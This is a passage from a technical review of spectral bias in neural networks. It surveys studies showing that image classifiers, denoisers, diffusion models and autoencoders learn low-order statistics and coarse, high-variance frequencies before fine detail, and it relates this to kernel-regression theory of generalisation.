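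To study deep networks, Refinetti and colleagues built substitutes for the CIFAR-10 training set. They trained a ResNet-18 on each substitute, tested it on real CIFAR-10 images, and noted how long its accuracy matched that of the same network trained on the real images.

| Substitute training images | What they reproduce | Steps before accuracy falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise fitted to each class | class means and covariances | about 50 |
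| Images from generative adversarial networks, one per class | the same, plus some higher-order structure | about 1,000 |
| CIFAR-5m, from a diffusion model | more higher-order structure | about 2,000 |

Refinetti and colleagues found the same trend in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer. It also appeared in a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, so random starting weights are not the cause.

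The pairwise period lasts only 50 steps, which is about an eighth of one pass through CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images. The later rows of the table are harder to interpret than the first because the experimenters could not add one order at a time, since no distribution has third-order structure and nothing beyond it. The second and third substitutes are better described as increasingly realistic.

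### Grafting the statistics of one class onto another

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on synthetic ones. In one test, they used a linear map to give the images of one class the mean and covariance of another while changing the pixels as little as possible. An aeroplane image edited to match the statistics of frog images still looks more or less like an aeroplane, but a network that uses only the mean and covariance should classify it as a frog.

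Early in training, networks often assigned the edited images to the class that supplied the statistics. After 1,024 steps on CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, did so for more than 40 per cent of the images, compared with 10 per cent by guessing. Towards the end of training, the share often fell below 10 per cent.

Belrose and colleagues also made images from scratch that matched the statistics of each class but were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on images that matched only first-order statistics than on images that also matched the covariance. Network size made little difference.

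The peak at around 1,000 steps is consistent with the 50 steps in the earlier study. Refinetti and colleagues measured when higher-order statistics begin to matter, and a network can keep getting better at using covariances after that. Belrose and colleagues also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 2,000 steps, which slows early training.

On MNIST, by contrast, accuracy on the synthetic images hardly declined, probably because noise with the mean and covariance of a digit class already looks like that digit. Synthetic CIFAR-10 images look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs. Low-order statistics therefore contain much of what a classifier needs for handwritten digits.

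Neither study separates amplitude from phase. The average aeroplane image has a bright object in the middle of a blue background, and the object's position is phase information even though it is a first-order statistic. Pairwise information is the same as amplitude information only when the statistics are the same at every position.

The covariance matrix includes even the finest waves, so a network that learns pairwise correlations first does not necessarily learn coarse patterns first. *Position* (2026) similarly distinguishes this bias from the frequency principle, and raises the possibility that networks learn common patterns first. If so, they would learn low-order and low-frequency patterns early because these are so common in natural data.

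### Cotton and lace

Textures come closer to having the same statistics everywhere, which is why Ricci and colleagues used them to compare amplitude with phase. They trained a fully connected network with 30 hidden units to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace. During training, they tested it on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases they had swapped between the two classes.

At first the network learned nothing. It then improved about equally on both test sets, so it was using the amplitudes. Later it kept improving on the ordinary patches but got worse on the exchanged ones, because it had begun to use phase.

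The gap between the two stages was small. That is puzzling, because theory suggests that phase should be extremely expensive to learn.

### Why phase is expensive when the spectrum is flat

Ricci and colleagues analysed a single neuron that has to distinguish two kinds of signal, each a row of N pixels. The first kind is Gaussian noise. The second is the same noise with the phase of one wave changed from φ to

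ψ = φ + ε sin φ + U,

where U is 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees at random. The term ε sin φ makes some positions of the wave more common than others. Adding U repeats this preference at four equally spaced positions, which leaves the covariance matrix exactly as it was. With ε = 1.2, the value in their simulations, the average of cos 4ψ is about 0.38, whereas for noise it is 0. Averages of products of two or three pixels are identical in the two classes, so the neuron has to use products of four.

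This task is narrower than finding edges. An edge depends on how the phases of many waves relate and can appear anywhere in the image, while the model changes one wave on its own and makes it more likely to appear at some positions than others. The results therefore apply to edges only by analogy.

Let **u** and **v** be the cosine and sine versions of the altered wave, and let a_u and a_v be the overlaps of the neuron's weights with them. The weights have length 1 and start in a random direction, so both overlaps begin at roughly 1/√N. For a flat spectrum, the average loss is

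L = 1 − c₁(a_u⁴ + a_v⁴) + c₂a_u²a_v² + smaller terms,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Lower powers are missing because the classes do not differ in lower-order statistics. A loss that depends on the fourth power of a tiny number is almost perfectly flat, and the neuron wanders for a long time before it finds the slope.

A rough calculation gives the cost. Write a for either overlap. A training step with learning rate η raises a by about ηa³. It also adds noise in all N directions, which lengthens the weight vector, and rescaling the vector to length 1 then shrinks a by about η²Na/2. Progress requires η to be below about a²/N, so the gain per step is at most around a⁵/N. Starting from a = 1/√N, the number of steps is

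∫ N da/a⁵ ≈ N³/4.

Ricci and colleagues prove the scaling for a single neuron trained on one new sample per step. With far fewer than N³ samples, the neuron finds nothing. With suitably small steps and far more than N³ log² N samples, it succeeds. For a 32-by-32 image, N is 1,024 and N³ is about a billion. The theorem covers only this setup, so it doesn't rule out faster learning by other methods.

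### How a strong wave lowers the cost

Ricci and colleagues then allowed the waves to have unequal variances, the same in both classes. They proved that the fourth-power terms in the loss are multiplied by λ², where λ is the variance of the altered wave. If λ is about √N, the signal at the start of training is

λ²a⁴ ≈ N × 1/N² = 1/N,

instead of 1/N². A signal of 1/N is what a loss depending on a² would produce, and neurons can learn from such a loss with only slightly more than N samples. The variances do not help to tell the classes apart. They only amplify the wave that does.

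The statements in this theory have different standing:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| With a flat spectrum, learning from phase takes about N³ samples | theorem |
| The signal in the loss is multiplied by λ² | proved |
| If the largest variances do not grow with N, about N samples are not enough | conjecture |
| If λ grows as √N and the other leading variances grow at least as fast, slightly more than N samples are enough to start learning the wave | conjecture |

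The conjectures are incomplete because Ricci and colleagues calculated the average movement of the weights but not the random fluctuations around it. They expect the fluctuations to vanish if the largest variances do not grow with N, but leave the calculation for the power-law case to future work.

In a simulation with N = 300, six waves had large variances, between about 13 and 54, and one of the weaker of these had its phase altered. The neuron first picked up all six, then dropped the five that were unrelated to the labels. The loss began to fall only after about a million steps, roughly ten times as long as the neuron took to find the group.

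This is the clearest case so far of a network putting weight on waves because of their variance alone. In linear regression, a strong wave unrelated to the label gains no weight if it starts with none. Here, weight on such a wave raises the variance of the neuron's input, and one term in the loss multiplies that variance by the signal. Putting weight on irrelevant waves therefore lowers the loss for a while.

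### Do a few components dominate in real images?

The conjectures assume that a fixed number of variances are very large and all the others equal 1. Ricci and colleagues justify this by saying that the variances of natural images fall faster than 1/rank, but in the ideal photograph spectrum they fall only as 1/rank.

The table compares this with the steeper slope of −1.35 that *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* measured for CIFAR-10. The table scales the average variance to 1 and assumes that each power law holds at every rank, which is risky for the measured slope.

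| Variance falls as | Pixels (N) | Share held by the ten strongest components | Components with variance of at least √N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/rank | 1,024 | 39% | 4 |
| 1/rank | 50,176 | 26% | 19 |
| 1/rank^1.35 | 1,024 | 69% | 5 |
| 1/rank^1.35 | 50,176 | 65% | 22 |

With the ideal photograph spectrum, ten components do not dominate, and their share shrinks as images get larger. With the measured slope, they hold about two-thirds of the variance at both sizes, which is reasonably close to the assumption. *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets* also describes around ten large eigenvalues followed by a bulk that falls faster than 1/rank. Still, a power law has no gap between large and small variances. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) finds roughly power-law eigenvalues for photographs of faces and patches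 of ImageNet pictures, so many real components fall between the theory's two groups.

Waves in between should get part of the benefit. Repeating the rough calculation with the signal multiplied by λ² gives a requirement of about N³/λ⁴ samples, which agrees with the conjecture when λ is √N. In the 32-pixel example, scaled to an average variance of 1, λ is about 50/f², so only the four waves at f = 1 have λ above √N = 32. A wave at f = 2 would need around 45,000 samples and a wave at f = 4 around 12 million. The number of samples grows as f⁸, whereas learning time in linear regression grows as f².

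These numbers should not be taken literally, since real networks have many neurons and real edges involve many waves at once. But they suggest that a steep spectrum makes networks learn from the phases of coarse waves long before those of fine ones. The speed-up that Ricci and colleagues describe therefore applies mostly to coarse structure. For waves with below-average variance (those beyond f ≈ 7 in this example), the power law makes phase harder to learn than a flat spectrum would.

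### Training with a shared spectrum

To see whether the effect exists outside the theory, Ricci and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the cotton and lace patches:

- **Original:** the patches as they were.
- **Flattened:** every amplitude set to 1, so that only phase differed between patches.
- **Shared:** cotton left alone, and each lace patch given the amplitudes of a cotton patch.

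Learning began much later on the flattened patches than on the originals, and the shared spectrum removed much of the delay. This happened with patches 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. The amplitudes contain no information about the class in either the flattened or the shared version, so they must affect learning in some way other than as clues to the label.

A ResNet-18 trained on ten broad ImageNet classes, such as dogs, boats and fungi, behaved the same way. So did one trained on CIFAR-100, with either stochastic gradient descent or Adam. Ricci and colleagues scaled the images so that overall contrast could not explain the difference, and for ImageNet they also removed the average image of each class.

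A power law shared by all the classes thus speeds up learning even though it contains no information about the labels. This counts against the view that the spectrum matters only because the classes differ in amplitude. However, it does not fully separate the effect of overall variance from that of class differences, because if the classes differ in a wave's phase, making the wave stronger also increases the difference in pixel values. The shared filters in Lin and colleagues' experiment had the same limitation.

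The ImageNet result is also harder to interpret than the one for textures. Photographs often have sky at the top and objects in the middle, so giving two classes the same amplitudes does not give them the same pairwise correlations. A network trained on images with shared amplitudes could still have used correlations between pixels at particular positions to distinguish the classes.

Flattening also strengthens faint noise, as whitening does, and this alone could delay learning. A fourth version of the images, with a shared spectrum that rises with frequency instead of falling, would help tell these explanations apart. If any uneven spectrum helps, learning should still be faster than on flattened images. If the benefit comes from amplifying informative coarse waves, learning should be even slower than on flattened images.

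## Networks that reconstruct or generate images

A network that outputs an image has to reproduce every wave in the target, whereas a classifier can ignore a strong wave that has no bearing on the label. Training usually minimises the squared difference between output and target, summed over the pixels. The Fourier transform preserves lengths, so this sum equals the total squared error over all the waves, and leaving out a wave of variance λ adds λ to the average error. In the 32-pixel example, where λ = 1/f², leaving out one wave at f = 1 adds as much error as leaving out 256 waves at f = 16.

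In *Image quality measurements and denoising using Fourier Ring Correlations*, Kaczmar-Michalska, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2022) showed that the squared error of a photograph depends little on fine detail. They removed all spatial frequencies above a cutoff from 50 pictures and repeated this for the full range of cutoffs. Almost all of the change in squared error occurred at cutoffs close to zero.

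### Which frequencies survive noise

A denoiser receives an image with added random noise and has to return the clean one. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and has standard deviation σ, it adds variance σ² to every wave. A linear denoiser multiplies each wave by a gain g, which leaves an average squared error of

(1 − g)²λ + g²σ².

Here (1 − g)²λ is the part of the picture that the denoiser loses, and g²σ² is the noise that it lets through. This is the loss for weight decay in a single layer again, with σ² in place of γ and a best weight of 1, so the best gain is

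g = λ/(λ + σ²).

Wang and Pehlevan (2025) show in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias* that training a linear denoiser is exactly equivalent to training it to reconstruct clean images with a penalty of σ² times the sum of the squared weights, where σ² is the variance of the noise.

For a power law λ = A/f^α, the gain falls to one half at the frequency (A/σ²)^(1/α), where λ = σ². With α = 2 this frequency is √A/σ, so doubling σ, the noise level, halves the range of frequencies with a gain above one half. The table uses the 32-pixel example, scaled so that the pixels have a standard deviation of 1, which makes λ about 50/f².

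| Noise level σ | Gain at f = 1 | f = 4 | f = 8 | f = 16 | Gain is one half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.44 | f ≈ 14 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.16 | f ≈ 7 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.01 | f ≈ 1.8 |

Even when the noise is as strong as the image (σ = 1), a denoiser can recover the coarsest waves almost intact, because the image concentrates its power in a few waves while the noise spreads evenly over all of them. For Gaussian images, no denoiser can do better than this. A non-linear network can do better on photographs, because edges make the phases of many waves depend on one another.

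### How long the gains take to learn

The denoiser's input is the noisy image, whose variance along each wave is λ + σ². By the argument for linear regression, each gain's distance from its best value shrinks as e^(−(λ+σ²)t). Noise therefore brings the learning speeds closer together. In the scaled example, the gain at f = 16 takes 256 times as long to learn as the gain at f = 1 when there is almost no noise, 43 times as long at σ = 1, and 4 times as long at σ = 4.

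A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and applying a trained denoiser at one noise level after another until almost no noise remains. The strength of each wave in the finished image therefore depends on the denoiser's gains at all these levels. Wang and Pehlevan calculated this strength for linear denoisers. They found that the training time a component needs to approach its correct variance λ in the generated images is roughly proportional to 1/λ, so a component with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long.

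The evening-out effect of strong noise disappears because the network has little to learn about a faint wave when σ² is much larger than λ. The best gain is then close to zero, and a network with small starting weights already begins there. The gain has to rise only at noise levels where σ² is similar to λ or smaller, and there the rate λ + σ² is at most about twice λ. The 1/λ law also holds for a network with a second layer and for a convolution with a kernel as large as the image, although the convolution learns every component faster by a factor equal to the number of pixels because it shares weights between positions.

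### Training order in non-linear diffusion models

Wang and Pehlevan then trained non-linear models, using a fully connected network and a convolutional U-Net, which shrinks an image in stages and enlarges it again. At intervals during training, they generated images and measured the variance of those images along each principal component of the training set.

| Network | Training data | Learning time proportional to | Slowdown for 1/100 of the variance |
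|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Gaussian, 256 dimensions | λ^(−1.08) | 145-fold |
| Fully connected | faces, components gaining variance | λ^(−0.48) | 9-fold |
| Fully connected | faces, components losing variance | λ^(−0.35) | 5-fold |
| Convolutional U-Net | faces | roughly λ⁰ | none |

The results for faces are split into two rows because the untrained model gave all components about the same variance, so only 57 strong components had to gain variance, while 2,914 weak ones had to lose it. For most fine detail, the model therefore learned to remove surplus noise rather than add texture. Wang and Pehlevan left out components that started within a factor of two of their target because the learning times for those components were unreliable. Fully connected networks learned in a similar order on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and animal faces.

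The U-Net's early images contained small coherent patches instead of a blurred face. The strong components all rose together, and the weak ones fell together later. Wang and Pehlevan conclude that the order is essentially absent. This is right within each group, but the strong group moved first. The paper attributes the result to small filters, which tie many frequencies together, and to the network's width. Networks with 4 channels per layer learned more slowly and more clearly in order of variance, whereas networks with 128 channels learned the components almost all at once.

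The variance explanation has a serious limit, because a common architecture can remove most of the learning order even in image reconstruction and generation, where the spectrum has its most direct influence.

U-Nets do learn pairwise correlations between pixels before more complex structure such as edges. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained a U-Net on grey CIFAR-10 images and also tested it on Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance. For about the first 1,000 steps, it denoised the real images no better than the Gaussian ones, so it was using only pairwise correlations. This is compatible with Wang and Pehlevan's result, because a network could learn the correlations at all spatial frequencies together and learn edges afterwards.

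*First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to very wide non-linear networks, which learn the eigenvectors of their tangent kernel in order of decreasing eigenvalue. Diffusion training shows the network each image many times with different noise. This repetition creates an additional group of very small eigenvalues, whose eigenvectors encode the noise on individual images. Learning these eigenvectors leads the model to copy its training images. Copying begins later when there are more training images.

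To test this, Urfin and colleagues computed the kernel of a convolutional network for small grey photographs of faces and kept only its leading eigenvectors, which approximates stopping training early. The generated faces were blurry with few eigenvectors, sharp and different from the training faces with more, and copies of the training faces with all of them. So a convolutional kernel can produce a coarse-to-fine order, although its eigenvectors are not individual waves. The separate group of small eigenvalues also appeared in a U-Net of ordinary width. When the experimenters suppressed that group with a penalty, the U-Net copied no faces in 10,000 steps, whereas about half of its outputs were copies without the penalty.

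### Coarse to fine while a single image forms

A trained diffusion model also builds each image from coarse to fine. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) compared the clean image a model predicts at each step with its final image and found that the low frequencies settled early.

The gain formula explains this without reference to training. Generation begins at high noise, where only the coarsest waves have a sizeable gain, and the gains of finer waves grow as σ falls. A linear denoiser that had learned all its gains at the same time would still generate coarse structure before fine. An image that emerges from noise as a blur is therefore not evidence that the network learned coarse structure first.

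The generation order arises because the image spectrum is steep and the noise spectrum is flat. If the noise had the same spectrum as the images, the ratio of λ to the noise variance would be the same at every frequency, and so would the gain. The noise spectrum can be chosen, and *Learning What Matters* (2025) shapes it to influence which components carry the training signal.

### Changing the loss

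If squared error delays the learning of fine detail because it gives weak frequencies little weight, a different loss should help networks learn that detail earlier. Degeorge, Couairon and colleagues (2026) tested this on ImageNet in *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching*, using flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. A model trained with squared error produced about 20 per cent too much power at low and middle frequencies and nearly 60 per cent too little at the highest frequencies.

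Their alternative loss works on the error e in each Fourier coefficient. Squared error pulls on a coefficient in proportion to e. The new loss is log(1 + e), multiplied by a weight e/e_max that training treats as a constant, so the pull is

(e/e_max) / (1 + e).

When e is much larger than 1, this hardly depends on e, so large errors in coarse structure no longer outweigh smaller errors in fine detail. Details such as the hay on a thatched roof and the pattern of knitted mittens appeared much earlier in training.

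After 50,000 to 75,000 steps, training with the new loss gave smaller errors at both high and low frequencies than training with squared error, but later squared error did better. Degeorge and colleagues therefore began with the new loss and gradually switched to squared error, which sped up training by as much as 40 per cent. After 750,000 steps, the Fréchet inception distance was only slightly better, at 2.13 instead of 2.21.

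They believe the new loss stalls because it is insensitive to phase. The formula they print does not support this, because it takes the magnitude of the difference between two complex coefficients, which depends on their phases.

### Images with equal power at every frequency

Kaczmar-Michalska and colleagues tested whether denoising networks inherently prefer low frequencies or whether the preference follows the power of the signal. They changed the images rather than the loss, rescaling 1,000 photographs so that all frequencies had equal mean power, and then trained a U-Net with squared error to denoise them.

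Kaczmar-Michalska and colleagues measured recovery with the Fourier ring correlation, which compares the Fourier coefficients of two images ring by ring. It is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. Recovery was much better at low frequencies on ordinary photographs, but far more even across frequencies on the power-normalised ones. They concluded that the low-frequency preference is a side effect of how power is distributed across frequencies in the images.

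The result is good evidence that a U-Net can recover fine detail about as well as coarse structure when both stand out equally from the noise. A linear denoiser could not have produced this result, because multiplying a whole ring by one gain leaves the ring correlation unchanged. The network must have used relations between waves, evidently across the spectrum.

The comparison is weaker evidence about learning order because it was made after 200 passes through the data, when a network that had learned coarse waves first could have reached the same even curve. The noise also differed, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for the ordinary images and 0.05 for the normalised ones. The experimenters chose the lower value to give a ring correlation of about 0.25 between noisy and clean images, so the noise still had about 15 times the power of the signal.

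During training on ordinary photographs, the network recovered low frequencies sooner than high ones. This happened with both squared error and a loss based on the ring correlation, which gives every ring of frequencies the same weight. Unequal weighting in the loss therefore cannot be the only cause. High frequencies in ordinary photographs are also weaker relative to the noise, which would delay their recovery under either loss.

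### Decoders that favour coarse patterns

A network's architecture can make it learn coarse structure before fine detail even when the spectrum does not. The clearest cases come from the deep image prior, in which a convolutional network with random starting weights learns to reproduce a single noisy photograph from a fixed random input. If training stops at the right moment, the output is cleaner than the photograph. Because there is only one input, input variance cannot set the order of learning. As with coordinate networks, the network itself determines how fast it learns coarse and fine structure.

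Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, trained networks on the sum of two sine waves of equal amplitude, one with 5 cycles and the other with 50. A convolutional network fitted the 5-cycle wave after 45 steps and the 50-cycle wave after 151. A fully connected network, which has no built-in distinction between coarse and fine patterns, fitted both at the same rate.

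When low-frequency noise was added to pictures rich in fine texture, the network fitted the noise before the texture, so no stopping point gave a clean picture. Stopping training early apparently works on ordinary noisy photographs because the picture is mostly coarse and much of the noise is fine.

Upsampling, the step that enlarges a grid of values, is a likely source of these networks' preference for low frequencies. Nearest-neighbour upsampling copies each value, and bilinear upsampling interpolates between values. Both are equivalent to inserting zeros between the values and then smoothing with a fixed filter. When a row grows from 16 to 32 pixels, the nearest-neighbour filter passes 92 per cent of the amplitude at f = 4 cycles per row but only 38 per cent at f = 12. The bilinear filter passes 85 and 15 per cent. Later layers can amplify the fine waves again, but they have to learn to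 do so.

Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, varied the upsampling and the images' spectrum separately. They trained image generators to reproduce ten pictures, using squared error as the loss. One set of pictures had two equally strong spectral peaks, at 10% and 80% of the maximum frequency. The other set came from CelebA, a collection of face photographs.

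| Upsampling | Two equal peaks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear or nearest-neighbour | low peak first | low frequencies earlier |
| Zero insertion or reshaping | both at about the same speed | low frequencies earlier |

Smoothing filters alone therefore produced the learning order when the power was equal across frequencies, and a natural spectrum alone produced it when the upsampling did not smooth. This design separates the two causes better than most classifier experiments, though it used only ten pictures at a time. With bilinear upsampling, the generator reproduced the high-frequency peak poorly throughout training, so the filter affected the final result as well as the learning order.

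Schwarz and colleagues found a similar dependence on power in discriminators, the networks that learn to tell generated images from real ones and so guide the generator in adversarial training. Discriminators struggled with frequencies that had low power, but not with high frequencies in general.

Other studies of decoders differ on which component matters most. In *The Devil is in the Upsampling*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) identified fixed upsampling as the main reason the deep image prior removes noise. In *On Measuring and Controlling the Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, Shi, Mettes and colleagues (2021) found that removing the upsampling layers made networks learn high frequencies faster but lowered the best quality they reached. In *Defects of Convolutional Decoder Networks in Frequency Representation*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2023) proved that convolution and zero-padding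 also tend to weaken high frequencies, more so in deep networks with small kernels. Their proofs leave out non-linear units, but experiments with such units were consistent with the proofs.

Convolution thus seems to create a coarse-first order in the deep image prior but largely remove one in Wang and Pehlevan's diffusion models. This is partly because fully connected networks have such an order only when their inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Width also matters in both settings. In Chakrabarty and Maji's experiment, networks with 1,280 channels generally fitted the fast wave first.

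### Good reconstructions, poor features

People often train networks to reconstruct images in the hope that the features they learn will help with recognition. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argue that squared error makes these networks favour the components that explain most of the variance in the pixels, which are less useful for recognition. They trained classifiers on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, after keeping only some of the images' principal components. Accuracy was 45 per cent with the strongest components, which held 90 per cent of the variance, and 55 per cent with the weakest, which held 20 per cent.

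Autoencoders compress an image and then reconstruct it. In experiments, both convolutional and fully connected autoencoders learned the strong components first and the weak ones much later. This would explain why features for recognition keep improving long after the reconstructions look good.

"Uninformative" is too strong a word for features that give 45 per cent accuracy when guessing gives 0.5 per cent. The weak set also has an advantage in the comparison because it contains more components. If these 64-pixel images followed the 1/f² law exactly, the weak set would contain about three-quarters of all the waves and the strong set about half. The experiment shows that low-variance components contain much information about the class, but it does not show that each one is more useful than a high-variance component.

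The mismatch between reconstruction and classification depends on the dataset. For images without backgrounds, a fifth of the dimensions was enough to align the two closely. Backgrounds, higher resolution and more classes made the alignment worse.

Reconstruction error is also a poor measure of the quality of the features. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification loss for one of each pair. At the same reconstruction error, recognition accuracy ranged from 50 per cent to almost 90 per cent.

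Adding Gaussian noise to the input does not help, at least in the linear theory. Keeping a component of variance λ lowers the denoising error by λ²/(λ + σ²), where σ² is the noise variance. This reduction increases with λ at every noise level, so a network with limited capacity keeps the same strong components as it would without noise. Hiding patches of the image can help, because it changes which components are worth keeping. Hiding patches improved the alignment for CIFAR-100 but mostly worsened it for handwritten Arabic digits, where the alignment was already good.

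Later work on generators only partly supports the claim about order. Degeorge and colleagues also found that networks trained with squared error learn fine texture late, and that a different loss makes them learn it earlier. But Wang and Pehlevan's wide U-Net learned the components almost simultaneously, which suggests that the delay is not inevitable. Neither study measured recognition, so neither tests whether learning the weak components sooner would produce better features.

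## When learning coarse structure first helps generalisation

The components that hold most of an image's variance are not always the ones that reveal what it shows. This matters for a popular explanation of why neural networks generalise, which means that they also classify images they did not see in training. The explanation has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Networks learn strong, smooth structure first. They start with input patterns of large variance and with functions whose output changes slowly.
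2. The labels of images depend mostly on that kind of structure.
3. Networks trained on images therefore generalise well.

The first premise is often true, with exceptions such as wide U-Nets, but it describes the order in which networks learn during training. To reach a conclusion about how much a network can learn from a limited number of images, the argument needs a link between training time and the number of examples, which kernel regression provides.

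### Which targets a kernel learns from few examples

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the test error of kernel regression with any kernel and dataset. The kernel has eigenfunctions, which are functions of the input, and each has an eigenvalue κᵢ. Write aᵢ² for the share of the target's power that lies on eigenfunction i, and m for the number of training images. If the labels contain no noise and nothing penalises large weights, the formula has a simple form. On average, the regression learns a fraction

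ℓᵢ = mκᵢ/(R + mκᵢ)

of the target's component i, where R is whatever number makes these fractions add up to m. The test error, as a share of the target's power, is

E = Σ aᵢ²(1 − ℓᵢ)² / (1 − Σ ℓᵢ²/m).

So m images are enough to learn the equivalent of m components of the target. The kernel divides this total among the components according to their eigenvalues, regardless of the labels. The eigenvalues also determine how fast gradient descent learns each component, so the components that take the fewest steps to learn also need the fewest examples.

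A simplified version of the 32-pixel example shows how much generalisation depends on the target. It has four octaves containing 8, 32, 128 and 512 waves, with variances of 1, 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64, which are the eigenvalues for a linear kernel. With 200 training images, R/m is almost exactly 1/16. A model that always predicted the average label would have an error of 100 per cent.

| Octave that determines the label | Fraction learned | Test error | Test error if all variances were equal |
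|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsest | 94% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Second | 80% | 7% | 71% |
| Third | 50% | 42% | 71% |
| Finest | 20% | 107% | 71% |

The regression fits its 200 training images perfectly in every case. When the label depends on coarse waves, it also predicts new images almost perfectly. When the label depends on the finest waves, it predicts new images worse than a constant guess would, and with 600 training images the error is still about 18 per cent. Compared with a flat spectrum, the steep spectrum improves generalisation for the first three targets and harms it for the last.

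Canatar and colleagues call the match between a target and the leading eigenfunctions task-model alignment. They measure it by cumulative power, the share of the target's power in the first k eigenfunctions. For the same data and kernel, a target with more cumulative power than another at every k has lower relative error at every training-set size.

They tested the formula on handwritten digits, using the tangent kernel of a two-layer network. The eigenvalues for pictures of 0s and 1s were very similar to those for 8s and 9s, but the cumulative power rose faster for 0s and 1s, so the test error fell faster. With a Gaussian kernel, the eigenvalues were also similar for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the cumulative powers were very different. The steepness of a spectrum is therefore a poor guide to generalisation unless one also knows how the labels' power is distributed across it.

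### Parity

Parity is the standard example of a target that such a learner cannot learn. Each input consists of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is their product. Flipping any bit flips the label, so no function of the bits changes more quickly.

For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖**x** − **x**′‖²/2σ²), each bit contributes a factor that is proportional to

1 + tanh(1/σ²) xᵢxᵢ′.

If all inputs are equally likely, multiplying out these factors shows that the eigenfunctions are products of bits. Each extra bit in a product multiplies its eigenvalue by tanh(1/σ²), which is less than 1. With 20 bits and σ² = 20, tanh(1/σ²) is about 0.05, so the eigenvalue of parity, the product of all 20 bits, is about 10⁻²⁶ times that of a constant function.

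Because the learned fractions add up to m, there is a limit on how much of parity the kernel can learn, whatever the value of σ. Parity has the smallest eigenvalue of the 2ⁿ eigenfunctions, so its learned fraction is at most the average, m/2ⁿ. With 20 bits and 10,000 examples, the kernel learns less than 1 per cent of the function. To learn half of it, the kernel would need at least half of the million or so possible inputs, which is closer to memorising than to generalising.

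All the bits have the same variance here, so the failure comes from the preference for smooth functions, not from an uneven input spectrum. Classifying pictures of dots by whether the number of dots is odd would pose a similar problem. Labels of photographs rarely work like this, since changing one pixel in a photograph of a cat does not change its label to "dog". The limit holds for kernel regression, and so for very wide networks that behave like it. Networks whose features change during training may do better.

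### Do the labels lie where the variance lies?

Lin and colleagues' accuracies on low-pass images seem to count against the second premise. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 95 per cent of unfiltered test images correctly, but only 16 per cent at r = 4, rising to 82 per cent at r = 12 and 91 per cent at r = 16. Yet the frequencies up to r = 4 hold more than half of the variance in the 32-pixel example.

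But the network had trained on sharp images and had never seen blurred ones. Its poor results could mean that the blurred images lacked the necessary information, or only that they looked unfamiliar. Training a second network on blurred images separates the two. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency and Scale Perspectives of Feature Extraction*, did this on ImageNet with images 224 pixels wide:

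| Cutoff r | Filter applied only in testing | Filter applied in training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 53.1% | 70.6% |
| 65 | 63.1% | 72.1% |
| 85 | 69.4% | 72.5% |
| 105 | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| 125 | 73.2% | 73.2% |

At r = 45, the filter lowered the original network's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Retraining recovered all but 2.6 points, so most of the loss came from unfamiliar input. This cutoff keeps only 13 per cent of the frequencies, which would hold about 80 per cent of the variance if α = 2. With these frequencies alone, the retrained network reached 96 per cent of the full accuracy.

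This supports the second premise fairly well, although r = 45 is not very coarse. A CIFAR-10 image contains at most 16 cycles in each direction, so the blurred ImageNet pictures still had far more detail than a sharp CIFAR-10 picture. Lin and colleagues found a similar difference on a subset of ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 reached 79 per cent at r = 32 without retraining. How much of the label can be predicted from low frequencies depends on the resolution of the images as well as their content.

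Whether learning coarse structure first helps also depends on the task. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) trained networks on filtered versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers), both of which have images of 32 by 32 pixels. As the low-pass filter removed more high frequencies, accuracy fell much more slowly on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. The useful information is mostly coarse in SVHN but spread over the spectrum in CIFAR-10.

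### Tasks that depend on weaker components

Fine detail is more useful than coarse structure for some tasks. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) describes networks trained to identify which of several large collections a photograph came from. Their accuracy was 82.0 per cent when trained on unfiltered images, 79.2 per cent on high-pass images, which keep fine detail, and 70.4 per cent on low-pass images, which keep coarse structure. The high-pass networks did better than the low-pass ones even though low frequencies hold most of the variance in photographs.

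Learning strong structure first can lower accuracy on new images. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), Şirin, Hou and colleagues studied tasks such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They used the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform, to remove the lowest frequencies from the training and test images, and then trained new networks. Accuracy rose by up to 10 per cent. A ResNet-50's accuracy on images of colorectal tissue rose from 84 to 88 per cent. The gain on CIFAR-10 was 0.6 per cent, and accuracy on galaxies and satellite pictures fell by about 1 per cent.

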